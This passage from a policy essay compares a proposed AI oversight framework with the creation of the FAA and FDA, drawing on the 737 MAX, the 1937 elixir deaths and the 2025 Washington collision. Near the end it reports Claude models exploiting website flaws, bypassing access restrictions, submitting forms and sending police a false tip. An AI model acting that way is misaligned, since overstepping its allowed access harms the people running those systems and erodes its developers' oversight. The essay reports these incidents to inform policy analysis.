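David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. The term covers regulators who come to serve the companies they oversee, and companies that shape rules to keep competitors out. Anthropic had a lot at stake when it published the framework. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and was in court with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

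The thresholds are the best reply to Sacks. They would put the duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals and exempt start-ups, which suggests that the aim isn't to keep out competition. The reply is incomplete, because a challenger that spends $1 billion on research before earning much revenue would face roughly the same compliance costs as an established company.

Safety advocates suspect a different kind of self-interest, and Hashim and Mowshowitz both read the October draft as Anthropic seeking protection from the government. The leaked text supports their reading better than Sacks's, because Anthropic had weakened the power that could be used against its own models. But a company with a commercial motive can still make a good proposal. The airlines' trade association backed an independent aviation agency in 1957, and few people would think worse of the FAA for it.

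After Congress creates a regulator, the agency can also become too close to the industry it regulates. Unlike the 1958 Act, Anthropic's framework at least doesn't tell the regulator to promote the industry.

### Delegated checking and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA authorises a manufacturer's employees to approve, on its behalf, much of the work on a new aircraft, because they know the design and the agency has too few engineers to check every part itself. Anthropic likewise relies on outside evaluators to deal with a similar shortage.

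The best-known failure of the FAA's arrangement involved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing had extended the software to work at low speeds, and in 2021 it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided what training airline pilots needed.

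A House committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did this work for the FAA perceived undue pressure.

Several safeguards in Anthropic's framework would help with the pressure on evaluators to please developers. The evaluator would work for a separate organisation with no financial interest in the developer, and could publish its concerns. Anthropic also proposes protection for whistleblowers and penalties for misleading statements. Random assignment would matter most, because an evaluator has less reason to please a developer that can't choose its evaluator.

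The safeguards are weaker against concealment. The FAA staff who misjudged MCAS were independent of Boeing, but they didn't have the facts. An evaluator under the framework would have a right to "reasonable responses" to its questions, but that right is of limited use if the evaluator doesn't know what to ask. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's November essay would have a better chance of noticing a late change to a model, though they may also grow sympathetic to the company's staff by working alongside them every day.

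The October draft would recreate some of the conditions behind the 737 MAX crashes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Mowshowitz adds that the government's only source of information from inside a company might be the evaluator that the company chose.

The FAA at least had the power to correct its mistake. It grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, later than regulators in China and Europe, but it did not need a court's approval. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a court that the danger was imminent.

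## Whether a disaster could build an AI regulator as it did the FAA

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, but a serious AI disaster might change that. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin (2007) call it a "commonplace assertion" that new regulation follows crises and tragedies. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) quotes their complaint that hardly anyone has tested this idea against the historical evidence.

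### How disasters lead to reform

In an influential 1984 account, summarised in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that reform becomes possible when a problem has officials' attention, someone has a solution ready and the politics are favourable. Advocates then have a short "window" to get their solution adopted. Statistics can draw attention to a problem, but Kingdon thought they often weren't enough without a crisis or a disaster, which he called a focusing event.

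The 1958 Act fits this account well. The collisions held officials' attention, Curtis had already described the agency, and both Eisenhower and Monroney wanted it. In the summer of 1956 there was plenty of attention but no plan, because Curtis's final report was still more than ten months away.

In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied which disasters have this effect. He defines a potential focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of worse harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter politically. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event usually doesn't create an opportunity for policy change, and that experience of a problem has to build up first, as it did between 1956 and 1958.

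The political situation before a disaster also matters. Birkland found that the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill did highly visible damage and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less tangible effects and came when the debate over nuclear power was already polarised, and it led to fewer concrete results.

### The sulfanilamide poisonings and the 1938 drug law

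In 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against mislabelled or adulterated medicines only once they were on sale. Its officials and a few outside lawyers drafted a stronger law, which Senator Royal Copeland introduced that June. David Cavers, one of the lawyers who worked on the draft, describes the next five years in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Drug makers fought the bill, publishers feared for their advertising revenue, and apple growers objected to its limits on poisonous spray residues. The New York Times seems to have put the bill on its front page only once, when it reported a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

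In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug for infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. According to the FDA, the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance and sent out 633 shipments. No law required it to test for toxicity. The medicine killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995).

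FDA inspectors recovered almost all of the 240 gallons, but they had the legal power to do so only because Massengill had called the product an "elixir". The word properly means a solution containing alcohol, and the product contained none. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* points out that the company would have committed no crime if it had called the product a "solution".

Cavers admits that Copeland's bill might not have prevented the deaths either. Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman therefore each wrote a provision requiring manufacturers to satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress added a version of Chapman's to the bill, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. The poisonings thus added a requirement to the law, whereas the collisions of 1958 mainly affected when Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act.

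In his 2010 history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter argues that the deaths had this effect partly because the agency and its allies in Congress shaped how the public understood them. According to a review of the book in the magazine Asterisk, newspapers had given the tragedy limited coverage, and most of the victims were Black men. Public sympathy grew after an official report drew attention to the death of a young white girl.

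Cavers calls the poisonings "directly responsible" for the new provision. This is compatible with Carpenter's argument, because the deaths gave officials an opportunity but the officials decided what lesson to draw from them. The two accounts are harder to reconcile on what the FDA wanted beforehand. The Asterisk review says the agency was already seeking power to approve drugs, but Cavers recalls that the drafters were told to keep it a policing body. Cavers had firsthand knowledge, though he was defending a bill he had helped write.

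### Disasters that changed little or led to poor rules

Government responses to disasters range from reorganising institutions to "cosmetically masking inaction", according to the publisher's description of *Policy Shock* (2017), which includes the chapter by Balleisen and colleagues. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy produced no significant regulatory change.

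DeLeo and colleagues explain that school shootings get attention but seldom change policy because each side of a bitterly contested issue responds to a disaster with its own account of the problem and its own solution. The same could easily happen after an AI-assisted attack. Some people would call for licensing, while others would blame the attackers or argue that American companies needed to move faster on defence.

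Even a new law doesn't prove that anyone learned much, since legislators often just send more money to existing programmes.

Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere, is a more disputed case. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had declined to approve it under existing American rules. Congress responded to the disaster in 1962 by requiring proof that drugs were effective, although the problem with thalidomide was safety. According to Asterisk, the reform bill was failing until Senate staff leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post.

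The Cato Institute (2024) disputes the heroic version of the thalidomide story, pointing out that the company seeking approval withdrew its application when the risks became apparent, and that the FDA learned of them at the same time as the public. Critics also blamed the 1962 rules for delaying new drugs. Asterisk's reviewer, who used to work at the FDA, replies that the delay has since disappeared and that the FDA's demand for randomised trials improved medical research. This is a reasonable defence of the rules, but it doesn't mean they fixed what went wrong with thalidomide.

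### Conditions that aviation met

Nobody doubted that the 1956 collision between two aircraft had killed 128 people. Some AI accidents would be as easy to recognise, such as a cyberattack that shut down a hospital's equipment. A pandemic started with a model's help would be harder to recognise. COVID-19 dominated the attention of Congress and the press, but DeLeo and colleagues found that it did not meet the usual definition of a focusing event because it developed slowly and across the whole world. People might also remember an AI-assisted attack as terrorism and give little thought to the model's role.

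Investigators may find it easier to establish what happened in an AI accident than the CAB did in 1957. A developer can record every instruction a model received and every action it took, and can run the same model again. This doesn't work if attackers ran a copy of the model on their own computers, and a record of a model's actions may not explain why it took them. AI also has no equivalent of the CAB. The duties Anthropic proposes for developers include reporting incidents, but don't provide for an independent board to investigate them.

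The largest difference is that engineers in 1956 already knew that radar, more controllers and unified control would keep aircraft apart. For AI, Anthropic writes in its framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", so Congress could not simply order testing of every frontier model after a disaster. The lack of a known remedy matters more than the other conditions, because a disaster can persuade Congress to act even if no one knows what would work.

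The drug law gives some reason for optimism, because it shows that a regulator can develop its methods after it gets its powers. Shortly after the law passed, Cavers doubted that anyone could solve the scientific problems of a comprehensive licensing system for drugs. The FDA went on to define the phases of clinical trials and bring randomised trials into wide use. But the FDA started with a simple animal test that would have exposed the poison in the elixir, and nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model will escape its developer's control.

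The CAA ran air traffic control itself, so it could order new radars within five months of the crash. But private companies build frontier models, and the government's AI testing centre is in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is "not a regulatory entity", as Baird (2026) writes in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*. Private companies also made drugs in 1938, though, so this difference would probably slow reform but not prevent it.

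Congress also had full authority over American airspace. It has similar authority over American AI companies and over what foreign companies sell in the United States, but anyone who has a model's file can copy it abroad. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), Ion Stoica, a computer scientist who co-founded several technology companies, warns that strict American rules could let other countries take the lead. Baird wants agreements with China, which neither the 1938 law nor the 1958 Act needed.

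Finally, the country could survive the Grand Canyon collision and learn from it. Flying continued, and Congress had time to act after two more collisions. The first serious AI disaster may be of a similar size, and a series of moderate accidents would most closely match the 1950s. But a country that waits for a disaster can't choose its size, and Anthropic chose the risks in its framework partly because the harm could be "severe, difficult to reverse". Once people have copied a model, nobody can reliably recall it the way inspectors could collect bottles of the elixir.

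### Whether Congress could act in time

Almost 26 months passed between the Grand Canyon collision and the Act. AI has recently changed a great deal in half that time. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the results are at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, 13 months later, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, more than sixteen times as high.

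If Congress moved at the pace it did in the 1950s, a disaster in October 2025 would lead to a law in December 2027. Any detailed rules Congress wrote for the models involved in the disaster would probably be out of date by then. This is a good reason to let an agency revise its own rules, as Congress let the FAA do.

The comparison is less informative about danger, because the index measures paid work and a model could do well on it without being any better at designing a weapon. The score also can't rise sixteenfold again, since it can't exceed 100%.

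Congress does not always take 26 months to act. The Act came 95 days after the Maryland collision, and the drug law came about eight months after the first public warnings about the elixir. In both cases a plan or a bill already existed. Without one, reform can take much longer. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, writes that reform often takes a decade or more, because causes are complex and policies are hard to design and carry out.

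Even a law passed quickly after a disaster would come too late to put some protections in place. Anthropic lists disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure among the measures that take years to build and "cannot be stood up in a crisis".

### Acting before a disaster

Congress doesn't always need a disaster to change regulation. Balleisen and colleagues cite the Acid Rain Program of 1990 as a regulatory change that no crisis preceded. For AI, the government could act on a worrying test result, which is roughly how Anthropic's framework would work. But a failed test has no victims, and Kingdon's account suggests that officials would find it easier to ignore than a disaster.

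Stoica objects on technical grounds that nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet, or with tools that don't exist yet. He would keep pre-release testing as a baseline but concentrate on how AI systems behave in use, with legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and fix them in good faith. This would suit frequent, limited harms. But he also wants regulators to target "demonstrable harms", which could mean they don't act on a catastrophic risk until the catastrophe has happened.

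Airlines now use a similar approach, called safety management, to look for signs of danger before an accident happens. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) describes how industry, labour and government groups formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 and agreed not to compete on safety. Airlines share data from ordinary flights, which analysts use to find problems such as a runway that aircraft are approaching too fast. Staff can report problems anonymously and without punishment. The article proposes an equivalent organisation for AI, with a button in every AI product for reporting unsafe results.

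This is probably the most useful thing AI companies could take from aviation, and they could start without a new agency. But it would work less well at first. Aviation safety analysts know from many accidents that a fast, badly aligned landing approach is dangerous, and AI companies have much less experience to draw on.

They would also have to decide what counts as a near miss. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites, some run by government agencies. The models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed restrictions on access to public data, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). One model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal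 Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic's own framework would probably not have required a report on any of these incidents. Its "critical safety incidents" involve stolen or maliciously altered models, catastrophic harm, injury or death after a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. These are closer to accidents and very serious warnings than to what airlines collect.

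A broader definition could cover any case in which a model gets past a restriction and affects something outside its developer's systems, whether or not it does harm. The exploited software flaws would clearly count, because a more capable model might do the same to a more important system. The false tip is a harder case, because it did little damage but nothing had stopped the model from sending it. If the definition covered every mistaken form, analysts might miss the serious reports among thousands of trivial ones.

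Although no one had died, the disclosure also prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS.

Congress could also prepare a plan before a disaster. Baird, a former adviser to the Commerce Secretary, proposes a bipartisan commission on the government's role, developers' and users' duties, information sharing and international agreements. It would report within six months, whereas Curtis took fifteen. Baird would require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies without waiting for the commission.

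The Curtis report is a good precedent for such a commission, but Congress created the FAA only after two more collisions. As one example, Baird praises a commission that urged American intelligence agencies to turn towards threats such as terrorism after the Cold War, but its advice did not prevent the attacks of September 2001 either.

### The Washington collision of 2025

On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The FAA was 66 years old and had far better data than the CAA ever had. The National Transportation Safety Board, which now investigates accidents, later counted 15,214 occasions from October 2021 to December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases they were less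 than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the FAA could have used this information at any time to spot the trend.

One helicopter route left at most 75 feet of vertical clearance below aircraft landing on one of the runways, according to Aviation International News' *Task Group* (2026). The FAA has since abandoned that route, but other problems remain. After the collision, the FAA put the word "should", which it uses to mean that a rule is optional, before every altitude on the helicopter chart. Its 2007 agreement with the Army still treats those altitudes as mandatory. Civil and military pilots were therefore working from conflicting rules, although Congress had created the FAA largely to end such conflicts.

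In September 2026 the victims' families were still urging Congress and regulators to make reforms, according to the Associated Press's *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision* (2026). Two months later, a National Academies committee reported that the airport's controllers had assigned no altitudes to helicopters during four days the previous week. The committee had found the same failure in recordings from the night of the collision.
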